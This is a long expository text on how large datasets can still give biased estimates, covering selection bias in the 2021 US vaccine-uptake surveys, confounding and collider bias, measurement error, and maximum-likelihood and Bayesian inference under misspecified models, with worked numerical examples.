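The 2021 vaccination campaign gave statisticians a rare chance to calculate ρ week by week. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, by Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, compared three online surveys of US adults from January to May 2021 with the count of first doses that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) compiled from state and local offices. The largest survey, run by Carnegie Mellon University's Delphi group with Facebook, collected about 250,000 responses a week. The Census Bureau's Household Pulse collected about 75,000 every two weeks, and a survey by the news outlet Axios and the polling company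 Ipsos collected about 1,000 per wave.

By mid-May, when the CDC count was about 62% of adults, all three surveys' estimates were too high. The last column of the table gives the size of a random sample whose standard error would equal the error in the column before it. That size is 0.62 × 0.38 divided by the squared error.

| Survey | Answers | Source of respondents | Error in mid-May | Equivalent random sample |
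|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | 250,000 a week | Active Facebook users | 17 points | 8 |
| Household Pulse | 75,000 per two weeks | Households with a known phone number or email address | 14 points | 12 |
| Axios–Ipsos | 1,000 per wave | Panel recruited by post | 4.2 points | 134 |

The small survey did much better than this on average. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (Yang, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) reports that its median effective sample size between February and mid-May was 859, against 15 for the Facebook survey.

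The official count may be wrong because reports of doses arrive late, so Bradley and colleagues repeated the comparison with the count 5% higher and 5% lower. The Facebook survey's error then ranged from 14 to 20 points, and Household Pulse's from 11 to 17. The CDC data would have to be off by much more than 5% to explain either survey's error. Smaller surveys can also be wrong. Of three other small or medium-sized online surveys that Bradley and colleagues examined, two also missed the official figure.

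The preprint of the same study, *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, explains why selection can bias three surveys of the same population by such different amounts. The relevant N is the size of the group in which self-selection began. If the Axios–Ipsos panel is representative and half of 2,000 people invited respond, N is 2,000 and its square root is about 45. If the households that the Census Bureau cannot reach by phone or email differ from the rest, selection begins with all 255 million adults, and the square root of N is about 16,000.

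### Why weighting did not repair the samples

All three survey teams knew that their respondents were not typical, so they gave more weight to answers from under-represented groups. The Facebook survey weighted by age, gender, state and some information from users' profiles, but not by education or race. Even after weighting, only 21% of its sample had no more than a high-school education, compared with 39% of adults, and 6% were Black, compared with 12% of adults. In Household Pulse data from March, 39% of people with no more than a high-school education had been vaccinated, compared with 67% of people with postgraduate degrees, so the under-represented groups explain part of the error.

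Education and race do not explain all of the error, because Household Pulse weighted on both, as well as on age, sex, state and household size, and its estimate was still 14 points too high. Weighting on education corrects the share of less-educated people in the sample, but it assumes that those who answered resemble those who did not. If people who answer government surveys are also more willing to be vaccinated than others with the same education, the error remains. Bradley and colleagues suggest that political allegiance and living in the countryside may have mattered, and neither large survey weighted on them.

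They also tried the reverse experiment, weighting one March wave of the Axios–Ipsos survey by only age and gender, instead of its usual elaborate weights, to approximate the Facebook survey's scheme. The estimate's error grew by one point, leaving it 2 points too high, while the Facebook survey was 11 points too high at the time. Most of the difference between the two surveys must therefore have come from whom they recruited or how they asked. Ipsos lends a tablet and an internet connection to panel members who have neither. Only 21 people in that wave were in this group, but leaving them out raised the estimate by half a point.

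Weighting can also make an estimate worse. For a weighted mean, Meng's formula replaces R with R times the weight and changes the second factor to √((1 − f + CV²)/f), where CV is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean. If CV is 1 and f is small, this factor is about 1.4 times as large as before, so weighting improves the estimate only if it reduces ρ by more than about 30%.

*Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) points out that Leslie Kish's effective sample size, the usual measure of how much information a weighted survey provides, reflects the extra variance from uneven weights but not the selection bias that remains. Uneven weights multiplied the variance of Household Pulse by about 4.6, so by Kish's measure its 75,000 responses had an effective sample size of about 16,000. Comparing the survey with the CDC count gives an effective sample size of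 12.

### Can a biased survey still measure change?

The Facebook survey's designers replied to a preprint of the study. Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), in *Big data, big problems*, accept that the survey overestimated vaccination, but they object to judging it by a task for which they did not build it. They wanted to detect sudden rises in symptoms, town by town, within days. This requires many answers, and a bias does no harm if it stays the same from one week to the next. (Bradley and colleagues note that the team had nevertheless published estimates of the level of vaccination.)

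Reinhart and Tibshirani's best evidence comes from ranking states by uptake. On 27 March 2021, the survey's ranking agreed only weakly with the CDC's, but uptake was then so similar across states that a random sample would also have ranked them poorly. In their simulations, a random sample needed nearly 4,000 people to rank the states as well as the survey did, far more than the 20 that the preprint had given as the survey's effective size. By early May, when uptake differed more between states, the survey's rank correlation with the CDC figures had reached about 0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement. A dataset's effective size therefore depends on the question asked of it.

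They also defend the survey's record on change over time. The error of a difference is the error at the second date minus the error at the first, so it vanishes if the two are equal. It is tempting to conclude that a difference is safe as long as people's response habits do not change. But Reinhart and Tibshirani's own model shows otherwise. Let the population consist of two equal groups. People in the first are twice as likely to be vaccinated as people in the second, and four times as likely to answer the survey, at 2% against 0.5%. If a share v of the first group has been vaccinated, the true rate is

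(v + v/2)/2 = 0.75v,

while the rate among respondents is

(0.02 × v + 0.005 × v/2)/0.025 = 0.9v.

The survey's estimate is always 1.2 times the true value. When v is 20%, the estimate is 18% instead of 15%, and when v is 80%, it is 72% instead of 60%. The bias grows from 3 points to 12 although nobody's willingness to answer has changed, and the survey overstates the rise by a fifth. The ratio is still correct, because both the estimate and the true value increase fourfold. Reinhart and Tibshirani use the model to correctly argue that a growing ρ does not mean a survey is getting worse. But the model also undermines the claim that changes in a survey's estimates can be trusted if people's response habits stay the same.

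The change in a mean is the average of each person's change. By the formula, if response habits stay steady, a survey measures that average correctly exactly when people's tendency to answer is uncorrelated with how much they change. A survey whose respondents are richer than average can still track a price rise that affects everyone equally. The Facebook survey could not properly track vaccination, because the people getting vaccinated were also more likely to answer.

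The data agree with the model. According to Yang and colleagues, uptake rose from 15.6% to 61.9% between early February and mid-May in the official count, and from 20.7% to 76.9% in the Facebook survey. The survey's rise of 56 points was about a fifth larger than the true rise of 46.

Yang and colleagues are nevertheless more favourable to the survey. They find that its estimates of week-to-week change had a median error of only 0.7 points and a median effective sample size of 10,113, compared with 15 for its estimates of the level of uptake. But the true weekly change averaged only about 3 points, so an error of 0.7 is about a fifth of it. The errors also run in the same direction, so over fourteen weeks they add up to about 10 points. With independent random samples of 10,000 each week, the error in the whole rise would be about 0.6 points, because it would depend only on the first and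 last samples. Putting the survey's actual error for the whole rise into Yang and colleagues' formula gives an effective sample size of about 38. The survey was poor at measuring the level of uptake but good at detecting changes in its pace. The 2023 preprint, *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data*, reports that the survey picked out four periods in which the pace changed, each overlapping with one in the CDC's figures.

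Reinhart and Tibshirani also object that a ρ calculated from a survey's total error mixes selection with misreporting, because the formula assumes truthful answers. They imagine a survey that only vaccinated people complete, and in which half of them misread the question and answer no. If half the population is vaccinated, the estimate is exactly right and the calculated ρ is zero, even though no unvaccinated people responded. This could matter here because the surveys worded the question differently. Axios–Ipsos asked whether respondents knew anyone who had received the vaccine, with "Yes, I have" as one of the answers, which may have made it easier to admit to being unvaccinated. Bradley and colleagues acknowledge that their ρ is therefore a general index of error. The effective sample sizes depend only on the total error, so this objection does not affect them.

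Random sampling does not protect a survey either if many people refuse to take part. Yang and colleagues compared the Facebook survey in India with a telephone survey that drew about 2,700 people at random each week. The Facebook survey was 37 points too high on average, with a median effective sample size of 2. The telephone survey was 14 points too high, with a median effective sample size of 9, even though its weighted sample closely matched the census on age, gender, education and urban residence.

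### Borrowing ρ from the last election

An outside figure usually arrives too late to correct the estimate it shows to be wrong, but it may help correct the next one. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* tests this on the 2024 US presidential election, using the successor to the survey that Meng studied. The survey's designers had matched its 60,000 respondents to the adult population on traits such as gender and race. Among people who had voted, ρ for Trump was still −0.0030, compared with −0.0045 in 2016. In California 4,035 respondents were equivalent to a random sample of 13, and in Wyoming 88 were equivalent to 17. These effective sizes count all respondents, including some who did not vote, which exaggerates the mismatch with the election result. But even among confirmed voters, the typical error for Trump was about 12 points.

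The paper then corrects the raw 2024 figures using information available before the election. It puts the average ρ from 2016 and each state's 2016 turnout into Meng's formula, then subtracts the predicted error. This reduces the typical error in Trump's share of a state's vote from 13 points to 5. The correction is consistent with the rule that a sample cannot reveal its own bias, because it relies on the 2016 results and on the assumption, which proved correct, that Trump's supporters would avoid the survey about as much as they had eight years earlier. If they had become more willing than other voters to answer, the same correction would have made the estimate less accurate.

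## Look for causes left out and quantities measured badly

Leaving out a variable that matters can bias an estimate as badly as selection can, even when the data include everyone. Researchers constantly face this risk when they compare people whose habits or treatments were not assigned at random.

### Omitted variable bias

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether coffee damages the lungs. Let X be how much coffee a person drinks, Y the damage to their lungs and U how much they smoke, each expressed as a difference from the average. The true relation is

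Y = βX + γU + e,

where β is the effect of coffee, γ is the effect of smoking and e is everything else, unrelated to both. Smokers also tend to drink more coffee, so a person's coffee consumption partly predicts their smoking:

U = δX + v,

where v is the part of smoking that is uncorrelated with coffee. This second equation describes a pattern. It does not mean that coffee makes people smoke. Substituting it into the first gives

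Y = (β + γδ)X + (γv + e).

The terms in the last bracket are uncorrelated with X, so a regression of Y on X alone converges to β + γδ. The term γδ is the omitted variable bias. Smoking is a confounder here, a variable that affects both the supposed cause and the outcome. Liu and Xie (2025), in *When Is Causal Inference Possible?*, derive the same formula for a medical treatment when the researcher also adjusts for other variables. There, δ is the remaining difference in U between treated and untreated patients who match on every recorded variable.

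Suppose coffee is harmless, so β = 0, and let γ = 1, δ = 0.3, and X, U and e each have variance 1. The variance of v is then 1 − 0.3² = 0.91, the last bracket has variance 1.91, and the standard error of the slope is √(1.91/n). The estimate converges to 0.30 as n grows.

| Observations | Standard error | Typical 95% interval | Distance from the truth in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.14 | 0.03 to 0.57 | 2.2 |
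| 10,000 | 0.014 | 0.27 to 0.33 | 22 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0014 | 0.297 to 0.303 | 217 |

With 100 people, the interval still includes zero about four times in ten. With a million it practically never does, although coffee does nothing.

In another world, nobody smokes, coffee does have an effect of 0.3, and the remaining noise has variance 1.91. If all the variables are normal, then in both worlds X has variance 1, Y has variance 0.09 + 1.91 = 2, and their covariance is 0.3. These numbers and the means determine a joint normal distribution, so someone who records only X and Y cannot tell the two worlds apart. The residuals look the same, the regression explains 4.5% of the variance in both, and any test of X and Y gives each result equally often in both worlds. The problem remains with more variables. *Identifying and estimating sparsest representations of linear Gaussian causal models* (2026)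 notes that in a linear normal model a causal effect, a hidden common cause or a combination of the two can produce exactly the same covariances.

Recording how much people smoke would separate these two worlds, but it would not show whether smoking leads to coffee or coffee leads to smoking. Suppose that coffee makes people smoke, and that each unit of it adds 0.3 units of smoking. Coffee then harms the lungs through smoking, and its total effect is 0.3. The joint distribution of coffee, smoking and lung damage is the same as when smoking leads to coffee, because a correlation has no direction. To estimate the total effect of coffee, a researcher should adjust for smoking if smoking leads to coffee, but not if coffee leads to smoking, and needs information from outside these data to know which is true.

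### Why there is no statistical test for confounding

The computer scientist Judea Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, argues that statistical methods alone can neither detect nor correct confounding. Pearl calls a concept associational if it can be defined from the joint distribution of the observed variables. Correlation and regression are associational, but effects and confounding are causal. A distribution describes the world under present conditions, and the laws of probability do not determine how it would change if someone intervened. If confounding had an associational definition, researchers could identify the confounders from the data, adjust for them and obtain causal effects without making any causal assumption. That would contradict Pearl's principle that "behind every causal conclusion there must lie some causal assumption". The argument is only as strong as this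 principle, but the coffee example supports the principle because one distribution there is compatible with two different effects. Pearl adds that a causal assumption, such as that a treatment does not change a patient's sex, matters just as much when there are more data.

Many researchers nevertheless believe they can test for confounding. Pearl attributes this belief to a common definition, which calls a variable a potential confounder if it is associated with both the supposed cause and the outcome. Researchers can check those associations in their data, but a variable through which the cause acts also meets the definition. For example, if drinking coffee leads people to smoke, and smoking affects the outcome, then smoking is associated with both but does not confound the effect of coffee.

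Another reason is that "confounding" has several meanings. In 1999 Greenland, Robins and Pearl noted that some authors use it for noncollapsibility, which means that a measure of association changes when one adjusts for another variable. This too is easy to check, but it can occur without any confounding. Take a randomised trial in which a drug raises the recovery rate from 50% to 80% among men and from 20% to 50% among women. The odds of recovery go from 1 to 4 among men and from 0.25 to 1 among women, so the odds ratio is 4 for both sexes. If half the patients in each arm are women, the overall recovery rate rises from 35% to 65%, an odds ratio of about 3.4. Adjusting for sex therefore changes the odds ratio from about 3.4 to 4, even though the drug was assigned at random.

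Liu and Xie explain the difficulty using potential outcomes. Each patient has two potential outcomes, one with treatment and one without, and a researcher sees only one of them. The assumption of no hidden confounding, also called unconfoundedness, is that treatment is unrelated to these two outcomes among patients with the same recorded traits. Checking it would require knowing how the treated patients would have fared without treatment. Liu and Xie therefore propose comparing the observational data with a randomised trial.

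### Partial tests and what they assume

Some forms of confounding do become detectable if a researcher is willing to assume more. The two coffee worlds match exactly only because all the variables are normal, and Schultheiss, Bühlmann and Yuan (2021), in *Higher-order least squares*, build a test on departures from normality. They estimate the slope in two ways, which for variables centred on zero are

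average(XY)/average(X²) and average(X³Y)/average(X⁴).

One test for a hidden confounder compares two estimates of the effect of X. The first is the ordinary regression slope, and the second gives much more weight to people with extreme values of X. If the effect is linear and the noise is independent of X, both converge on the true slope. A hidden confounder generally makes them converge on different values, but if the data are normally distributed, they still agree and the test detects nothing.

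The test can need a lot of data. Suppose smoking, U, has only two levels, +1 for half the population and −1 for the rest, and the other noise terms are normal. The ordinary slope still converges on 0.30, and the second estimate converges on about 0.284. A researcher would need roughly 36,000 people for an 80% chance of detecting this gap at the 5% level, but only about 170 for the same chance of finding the false effect of coffee significant. A gap can also arise without any hidden cause if the effect of X is curved.

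Researchers can also identify effects despite correlated normal noise if the effects are nonlinear and grow more slowly than a straight line, according to a result described in *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026). The paper adds that no such result holds for arbitrary nonlinear models with hidden variables.

Karlsson and Krijthe (2025), in *Falsification of Unconfoundedness by Testing Independence of Causal Mechanisms*, test for hidden confounding with data from several places, such as hospitals. At each hospital the researcher fits a model of who gets the treatment and a model of how patients fare. The test assumes that treatment policies vary between hospitals independently of whatever determines the outcomes. Without hidden confounding, the coefficients of the two models should then also vary independently. If some hospitals have sicker patients in a way that nobody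 records, and doctors respond by treating more of them, those hospitals will have both more treatment than their records predict and worse outcomes, so the coefficients will be related. But the coefficients could also be related because richer hospitals both treat more patients and nurse them better. Karlsson and Krijthe acknowledge that a positive test shows that at least one assumption is false but not which one.

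### How adjusting can add bias

Some adjustments create bias that was not there before, so adjusting for everything on record is not a safe way to avoid the bias from a missing confounder.

Suppose now that nobody smokes and that coffee has no effect on the lungs, so that X and Y are independent, each with variance 1. A regression of Y on X converges on zero, which is correct. Coffee gives people palpitations and lung damage makes them cough, so both send people to the doctor. Let the number of visits, relative to the average, be C = X + Y + w, where w is independent noise with variance 1. If the researcher adjusts for visits, the slopes b for coffee and c for visits must reproduce the covariances of X and C with Y:

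0 = b + c
1 = b + 3c.

The solution is c = 0.5 and b = −0.5, so coffee appears to protect the lungs. Among people who see the doctor equally often, coffee accounts for more of the heavy coffee drinkers' visits, so lung damage must on average account for fewer. The adjusted regression looks better by the usual standards because it explains half the variance of Y instead of none, and the standard error for coffee falls from 1/√n to 0.87/√n. A variable like C, which two others influence, is called a common effect, or collider.

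Adjusting for a variable can create bias even when that variable comes before the treatment. Carabali's *Confounding II* (2022), a lecture for McGill University, quotes the textbook *Modern Epidemiology* on this point. Suppose that a stressful job makes people drink coffee, that childhood asthma damages the lungs, and that both led to sick days in the past. If every influence and every noise term is the same size, adjusting for past sick days gives coffee a false effect of −0.2 on lung damage, while the unadjusted estimate is correctly zero. Past sick days are a potential confounder by the common definition because they are associated with both coffee and lung damage.

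Other adjustments enlarge an existing bias. Suppose again that smoking confounds the effect of coffee, and that half the variance in coffee drinking comes from its local price, which has nothing to do with smoking or lungs. Adjusting for price removes half the variance of X but leaves its covariance with Y at 0.3. The estimate moves from 0.30 to 0.3/0.5 = 0.60, twice as far from the truth.

Ge and Ham report a similar problem with matching people before comparing how their outcomes change over time. Earlier researchers had found that matching on pre-treatment outcomes can bias an estimator that would be unbiased without matching. Suppose the treated group averages 60 points on a test, the untreated group averages 50, and neither average would change without treatment. If a researcher matches each treated person to an untreated person with the same first score, the matched untreated people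 also average 60, but partly through luck. If half the variance within the untreated group is temporary, they will average 55 the next time, and a treatment with no effect will seem to raise scores by 5 points.

The review *Confounder Selection* (2022) describes Tyler VanderWeele and Ilya Shpitser's rule that researchers should adjust for variables that precede the treatment and cause the treatment, the outcome or both. If any set of the recorded variables is enough to remove confounding, the set this rule picks is too. The rule leaves out the sick days, which cause neither coffee drinking nor lung damage. VanderWeele later revised it to leave out variables like the coffee price as well, and to include stand-ins for unrecorded confounders. Applying the rule requires knowing what causes what, so researchers still need the causal assumptions that Pearl asks for. Economists often add variables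 to a regression and take a stable coefficient as a sign that the model is sound, but this check can also mislead them if they lack that causal knowledge. Chen and Pearl (2015) show that adding some variables shifts a correct coefficient, as adding the doctor's visits did, and so raises a false alarm.

Researchers can also use the common-effect pattern to detect a confounder. Like rainfall in Koopmans's crop market, the price of coffee is an instrument, a variable that affects the outcome only through the supposed cause. Coffee drinking is a common effect of price and smoking, so people who drink a lot of coffee where it is expensive are especially likely to smoke. Among people who drink equal amounts, those who pay higher prices will therefore have worse lungs. Without a confounder, lung damage would be unrelated to price among people who drink equal amounts.

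Huber and Kueck (2022), in *Testing the identification of causal effects in observational data*, turn this into a test and apply it to the effect of having more children on mothers' paid work. Their suspected instrument is the sex of the first two children, since parents of two boys or two girls are more likely to have a third child. The results mostly point to a violation, meaning that either the children's sex affects work other than through family size, or something unrecorded affects both family size and work.

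Researchers who have an instrument usually use it to estimate the effect itself, because this does not require them to have recorded every confounder, though it does require other assumptions. Huang and McCartan (2026), in *Relative Bias Under Imperfect Identification in Observational Causal Inference*, discuss a study of surveillance and protest in communist Poland, in which the instrument was the number of local priests who secretly worked with the security service. According to the study, the Church assigned priests to parishes at random, but it may have reserved posts in restive cities for priests who seemed hard to recruit. Compromised priests may also have influenced their parishioners directly. Huang and McCartan show that hidden confounding, which is the reason researchers choose this method, also amplifies the bias from such violations.

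### Flexible methods and many covariates

Machine-learning methods can fit curves and interactions among hundreds of variables without the researcher specifying them. This removes errors about the shape of the relation between recorded variables, but the coffee example contains no such error. When smoking is not recorded, the average lung damage among people who drink X units of coffee is 0.3X, and even a perfect learner with unlimited data would converge on that line.

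Adding covariates helps only to the extent that they reveal the missing variable. *Measurement Induced Confounding* (2026) points out that the usual assumption requires researchers to have measured all the confounders without error. Suppose that a questionnaire gives W = U + m, where m is independent error with variance s. Adjusting for W instead of U leaves a false effect of

0.3 × s/(0.91 + s).

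If s is 1, so that half the variance in the answers is error, the false effect falls only from 0.30 to 0.16. Averaging ten questionnaires with independent errors cuts s to 0.1 and the false effect to 0.03, so in this case adding covariates nearly solves the problem. But if smokers who hide their habit do so on every form, the ten errors are the same, and the false effect stays at 0.16. The blog post *Barren proxies* (notstatschat, 2013) remarks that almost every variable in statistics is a stand-in of this kind if one looks closely enough.

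*Confounder Detection via Treatment Intent* (Plečko, Okanović and colleagues, 2026) used three large hospital databases to estimate how mechanical ventilation affects deaths among the intensive care patients who receive it. After adjustment for age, sex, a severity score and vital signs, ventilation appeared to raise mortality considerably in all three. Doctors would strongly reject this finding, since they often ventilate patients because those patients are in danger. Plečko and colleagues call the result a near-certain sign of hidden confounding. The agreement between databases is not evidence that ventilation raises mortality, because doctors in all of them presumably respond to signs of illness that the records omit. The case for confounding rests on medical knowledge, not on the data, and would be wrong if doctors were mistaken about ventilation.

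They then searched the clinical notes of one database for the missing confounders. They selected 2,000 pairs, each with one ventilated and one unventilated patient who had about the same predicted chance of ventilation. For each medical term that appeared only in the ventilated patient's notes, they deleted the term and checked whether a language model's prediction of ventilation fell by more than one percentage point. Of the 20 terms they found most often, they judged 17 to be clinically plausible confounders, including pneumonia and fluid around the lungs. They added these to the analysis using causal forests, a flexible machine-learning method, but the estimates did not change significantly. They attribute this to doctors writing down even highly relevant conditions for only a minority of patients, which makes the terms noisy measures of those conditions.

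Searching more variables can make a false conclusion more likely. Ramos (2026), in *Asymptotic emergence of statistically supported false causal interpretation under unmeasured confounding*, considers a hidden cause of an outcome that also affects many recorded variables, none of which affects the outcome. Smoking, for example, damages the lungs, but it also leads people to carry lighters and stains their fingers. As a dataset grows to include more variables, it will eventually include some of these, and as the number of people grows, their associations with lung damage become statistically certain. A researcher who treats a significant association as an effect will then almost surely conclude that lighters or stained fingers damage the lungs. Guarding against chance findings or repeating the study does not help, because the associations are real and will replicate.

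### Measurement error

Random error in the recorded value of X does not average out of a slope. Suppose a researcher records X* = X + m, where m is independent of everything else. The covariance of X* with Y is still β × var(X), but the variance of X* is var(X) + var(m). The regression therefore settles on

β × var(X) / (var(X) + var(m)).

The fraction, called the reliability ratio, is always below one, so the estimated slope is too close to zero, and the sample size does not appear in it. Let blood pressure rise by 2 units for each gram of salt that a person usually eats in a day. Let usual intake have a standard deviation of 3 grams, and let a one-day food diary miss it by a random error of the same size. The ratio is 9/(9 + 9) = 0.5, and the estimate settles on 1. If other influences on blood pressure have a standard deviation of 15, the standard error is about 0.37 with 100 people and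 0.037 with 10,000. In the larger study the estimate is about 27 standard errors from the truth. With normal variables, the data would look the same if the diaries were perfect and the true effect were 1. (Random error in Y is less harmful, because it widens the scatter but does not change the slope.)

Collecting more diaries per person reduces this bias, but recruiting more people does not. Averaging nine independent days cuts the error variance from 9 to 1 and raises the ratio of true to total variance from 0.5 to 0.9. Two diaries per person are enough to estimate the ratio for a single diary, because it equals the correlation between the two if their errors are independent. Dividing the single-diary slope by 0.5 then recovers the true value of 2. But if some people habitually under-report, and such habits account for a third of the error variance, the two diaries correlate at (9 + 3)/18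 = 0.67 and the corrected slope is only 1.5.

A calibration error, like that of the shrunken ruler, affects every reading from the instrument in the same way. Even a small error can greatly change how many people fall above a threshold. In a population with a true mean blood pressure of 125 and a standard deviation of 15, about 16% of people have a pressure above 140, but a cuff that reads 5 units too high would put 25% there. Comparisons between people are unaffected only if the error is the same for everyone. If nurses use the faulty cuff on the patients who take a drug and a good one on the others, a drug with no effect will appear to raise blood pressure by 5 units.

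## Ask where the estimate goes if the model is wrong

When the researcher left out smoking, the coefficient on coffee in the regression for lung damage converged to 0.30 instead of zero. Estimates from wrong models usually converge, but to a value that depends on the model as well as on the world. Statisticians can often calculate that value for a particular mistake, and so find out how much harm the mistake would do.

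### The closest member of a wrong model

Here a model is a family of probability distributions p_θ, one for each value of a parameter θ. The model is misspecified if the family does not include p₀, the true distribution of the data.

Maximum likelihood, the most common way to fit a model, chooses the θ that makes the observed data most probable. This is also the θ with the highest average of log p_θ(x) over the observations x. As the data grow, that average approaches its expected value under the true distribution. Compare this with the value that the true distribution itself would reach:

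D(p₀, p_θ) = E[log p₀(x)] − E[log p_θ(x)],

where E stands for the average over the true distribution. Only the last term depends on θ, so the θ with the highest likelihood in the long run is the θ with the smallest D. Statisticians call D the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The θ that makes it smallest is the pseudo-true value.

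Suppose that a coin is fair, but a researcher is sure that it lands heads either 40% or 70% of the time. With natural logarithms, the divergence from the fair coin is 0.020 for 40% and 0.087 for 70%. Each toss therefore adds about 0.067, on average, to the log odds in favour of 40%, and after 1,000 tosses the odds have typically grown by a factor of about 10²⁹. The researcher becomes almost certain that the coin lands heads 40% of the time, which is false. The theorems on Bayesian convergence do not apply here, because they assume that the true hypothesis has a prior probability above zero.

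Fortunati, Gini and colleagues trace the history of this result in *Performance Bounds for Parameter Estimation under Misspecified Models* (2017). Berk studied the Bayesian case in 1966, Huber proved in 1967 that maximum likelihood estimates converge even under a wrong model, and Akaike pointed out in 1972 that they converge on the value that gives the smallest divergence from the true distribution. Halbert White extended the theory in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models* (1982) and warned that the limit may or may not be the right value of the quantity of interest. In *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (2006), Kleijn and van der Vaart extended the Bayesian result to models with infinitely many parameters, such as those that allow any smooth regression curve. The posterior still concentrates near the member of the model closest to the true distribution,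 provided that the prior gives enough probability to the area around that member and the model is not too complex.

### Fitting a normal curve to lognormal data

A researcher wants to know the median waiting time at a clinic. Suppose the logarithm of the waiting time in hours is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation σ = 1. Waiting times are then lognormal, with many short waits and a few very long ones. The median is 1 hour, because half of the logarithms are below zero. The very long waits raise the mean to e^0.5 = 1.65 hours, and the variance is 4.67.

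The researcher assumes that the waiting times themselves are normal, with mean m and variance s². The expected log probability is then

−½ log(2πs²) − (4.67 + (1.65 − m)²) / (2s²),

which is highest when m = 1.65 and s² = 4.67. In a normal curve the median equals the mean, so the researcher's estimate of the median settles on 1.65 hours, 65% too high. Its standard error is √4.67/√n = 2.16/√n. With 100 patients, the estimate is typically 3 standard errors from the true median, and with 10,000 it is 30.

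The fault is easy to see in these data. The fitted curve puts 22% of waiting times below zero, although none are negative, and about 69% of patients wait less than the supposed median. Andrews and colleagues call this statistical misspecification, which can be detected with enough data. The next section discusses how far one can rely on tests of fit. A simple remedy is to use the sample median, which converges on the true value of 1 whatever the shape of the distribution.

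The same wrong model would have done no harm if the researcher had wanted the mean. Wu and Martin (2020), in *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference*, note that in exponential families, a large class of models that includes the normal, the member closest to the truth always has the true mean. Kleijn and van der Vaart prove a similar result for regression, where a Bayesian who wrongly assumes normal errors will still find the right curve under fairly general conditions. Since a model is almost always wrong, the more useful question is whether its mistake affects the estimand.

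In other cases the pseudo-true value is useless. Kelly, Warne and colleagues (2025) point out in *Simulation-based Bayesian inference under model misspecification* that the Kullback–Leibler divergence is very sensitive to outliers. Log p_θ(x) falls steeply for values that are nearly impossible under the model, so a few such values can dominate the average. Suppose everyone in a dataset is 1.7 metres tall, but a clerk entered 1% of the heights in centimetres. Fitting a normal model will give an average height of 0.99 × 1.7 + 0.01 × 170 ≈ 3.4 metres.

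If the learner's own choices determine what data come in, the estimate may also have no single value to settle on. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (Dai, 2025) simulates a decision-maker who could be a seller setting prices. The seller assumes that revenue is a quadratic function of price, but it actually drops sharply near the supposed best price. In each period the seller draws a parameter value from the posterior and charges the price that would be best if that value were true. Dai proves that the posterior concentrates on a set of pseudo-true values. In the simulations the estimates never settled on one of them, and the seller's revenue stayed below what the best price would have earned, by about the same amount each period.

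### Wrong width and wrong centre

A wrong model can also give the wrong standard error. The clinic example shows this when the researcher uses the same normal model to estimate three quantities. The last two columns of the table give the coverage of 95% intervals in very large samples.

| Quantity | True value | Estimate settles on | Coverage, usual interval | Coverage, robust interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
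| Mean | 1.65 | 1.65 | 95% | 95% |
| Variance | 4.67 | 4.67 | 21% | 95% |
| Median | 1 | 1.65 | 0% | 0% |

The interval for the variance has the right centre but the wrong width. If the waiting times were normal, the standard error of the estimated variance would be 4.67 × √(2/n), or 6.6/√n. But lognormal data contain occasional huge values, which make the estimated variance vary much more between samples, so its real standard error is 49.6/√n. The usual interval is therefore 7.5 times too narrow and contains the true variance only 21% of the time. More data will not change this coverage, because both standard errors shrink at the same rate. The interval for the median has the wrong centre, so its coverage falls to zero as the sample grows, as in the biased poll.

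Researchers can correct the width with a robust standard error, also known as the sandwich formula. The usual standard error depends only on V, the curvature of the log-likelihood at its peak. A sharper peak gives a narrower interval. The robust one also uses Λ, which measures how much the slope of the log-likelihood varies from one observation to the next. The variance of the estimate is

V⁻¹ Λ V⁻¹ / n,

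with Λ as the filling between two slices of V⁻¹. If the model is right, Λ equals V and the formula reduces to the usual V⁻¹/n. For the clinic's variance, V⁻¹ is 43.6 and V⁻¹ΛV⁻¹ is about 2,460, and their square roots are the 6.6 and 49.6 above. The researcher can estimate Λ directly from the data, so the formula does not need the model to be true, though with data as skewed as these it needs a very large sample.

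Bayesian posteriors have the same defect. Wu and Martin report that Kleijn and van der Vaart showed in a second paper (2012) that the posterior under a wrong model becomes a normal curve centred on the maximum likelihood estimate, but with variance V⁻¹/n. Its intervals can therefore have coverage arbitrarily far below the stated level. *Asymptotic normality, concentration, and coverage of generalized posteriors* (2019) sets out the technical conditions of their theorem, and Brunel (2026), in *Bernstein-von Mises theorem for log-concave posteriors*, proves a version that replaces the usual smoothness conditions with convexity. Bochkina (2022), in *Bernstein - von Mises theorem and misspecified models*, concludes that the standard posterior may be the wrong tool for inference or prediction when the model is misspecified, and reviews the alternatives.

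One alternative is to raise the likelihood to a power η between 0 and 1, which makes each observation count for less and widens the posterior. Wu and Martin compare four ways of choosing η. Tuning η until the intervals reach their stated coverage did best, but in some examples the misspecification was too severe for any of the four. A single power may not be enough because different parameters can need different values of η. In the clinic example, the right interval for the variance requires η of about 1/56, which would make the interval for the mean 7.5 times too wide.

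Frazier, Kohn and colleagues (2023), in *Reliable Bayesian Inference in Misspecified Models*, replace the likelihood with an approximation built from its slopes, which gives intervals the right width without any tuning. But they define an interval as well calibrated if it contains the pseudo-true value, rather than the true value, with the stated probability. A perfectly calibrated 95% interval for the clinic's median would contain the pseudo-true value, 1.65, in 95% of studies and the true median in almost none.

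### Choosing among wrong models

Researchers often use Bayes's rule to compare whole models instead of parameter values within one model. If all the models are wrong, the comparison can give one of them a probability close to 1, chosen more or less at random.

Two models of the fair coin give it a 40% and a 60% chance of landing heads. They are equally wrong, so comparing them should end in a tie. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 60% by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. If the odds start even, they are therefore 1.5 to the power of heads minus tails after any number of tosses. In 10,000 tosses, heads and tails typically differ by about 100. A count of 5,050 heads is unremarkable, but it gives odds of about 4 × 10¹⁷ to 1 in favour of 60%, and 4,950 heads gives the same odds in favour of 40%.

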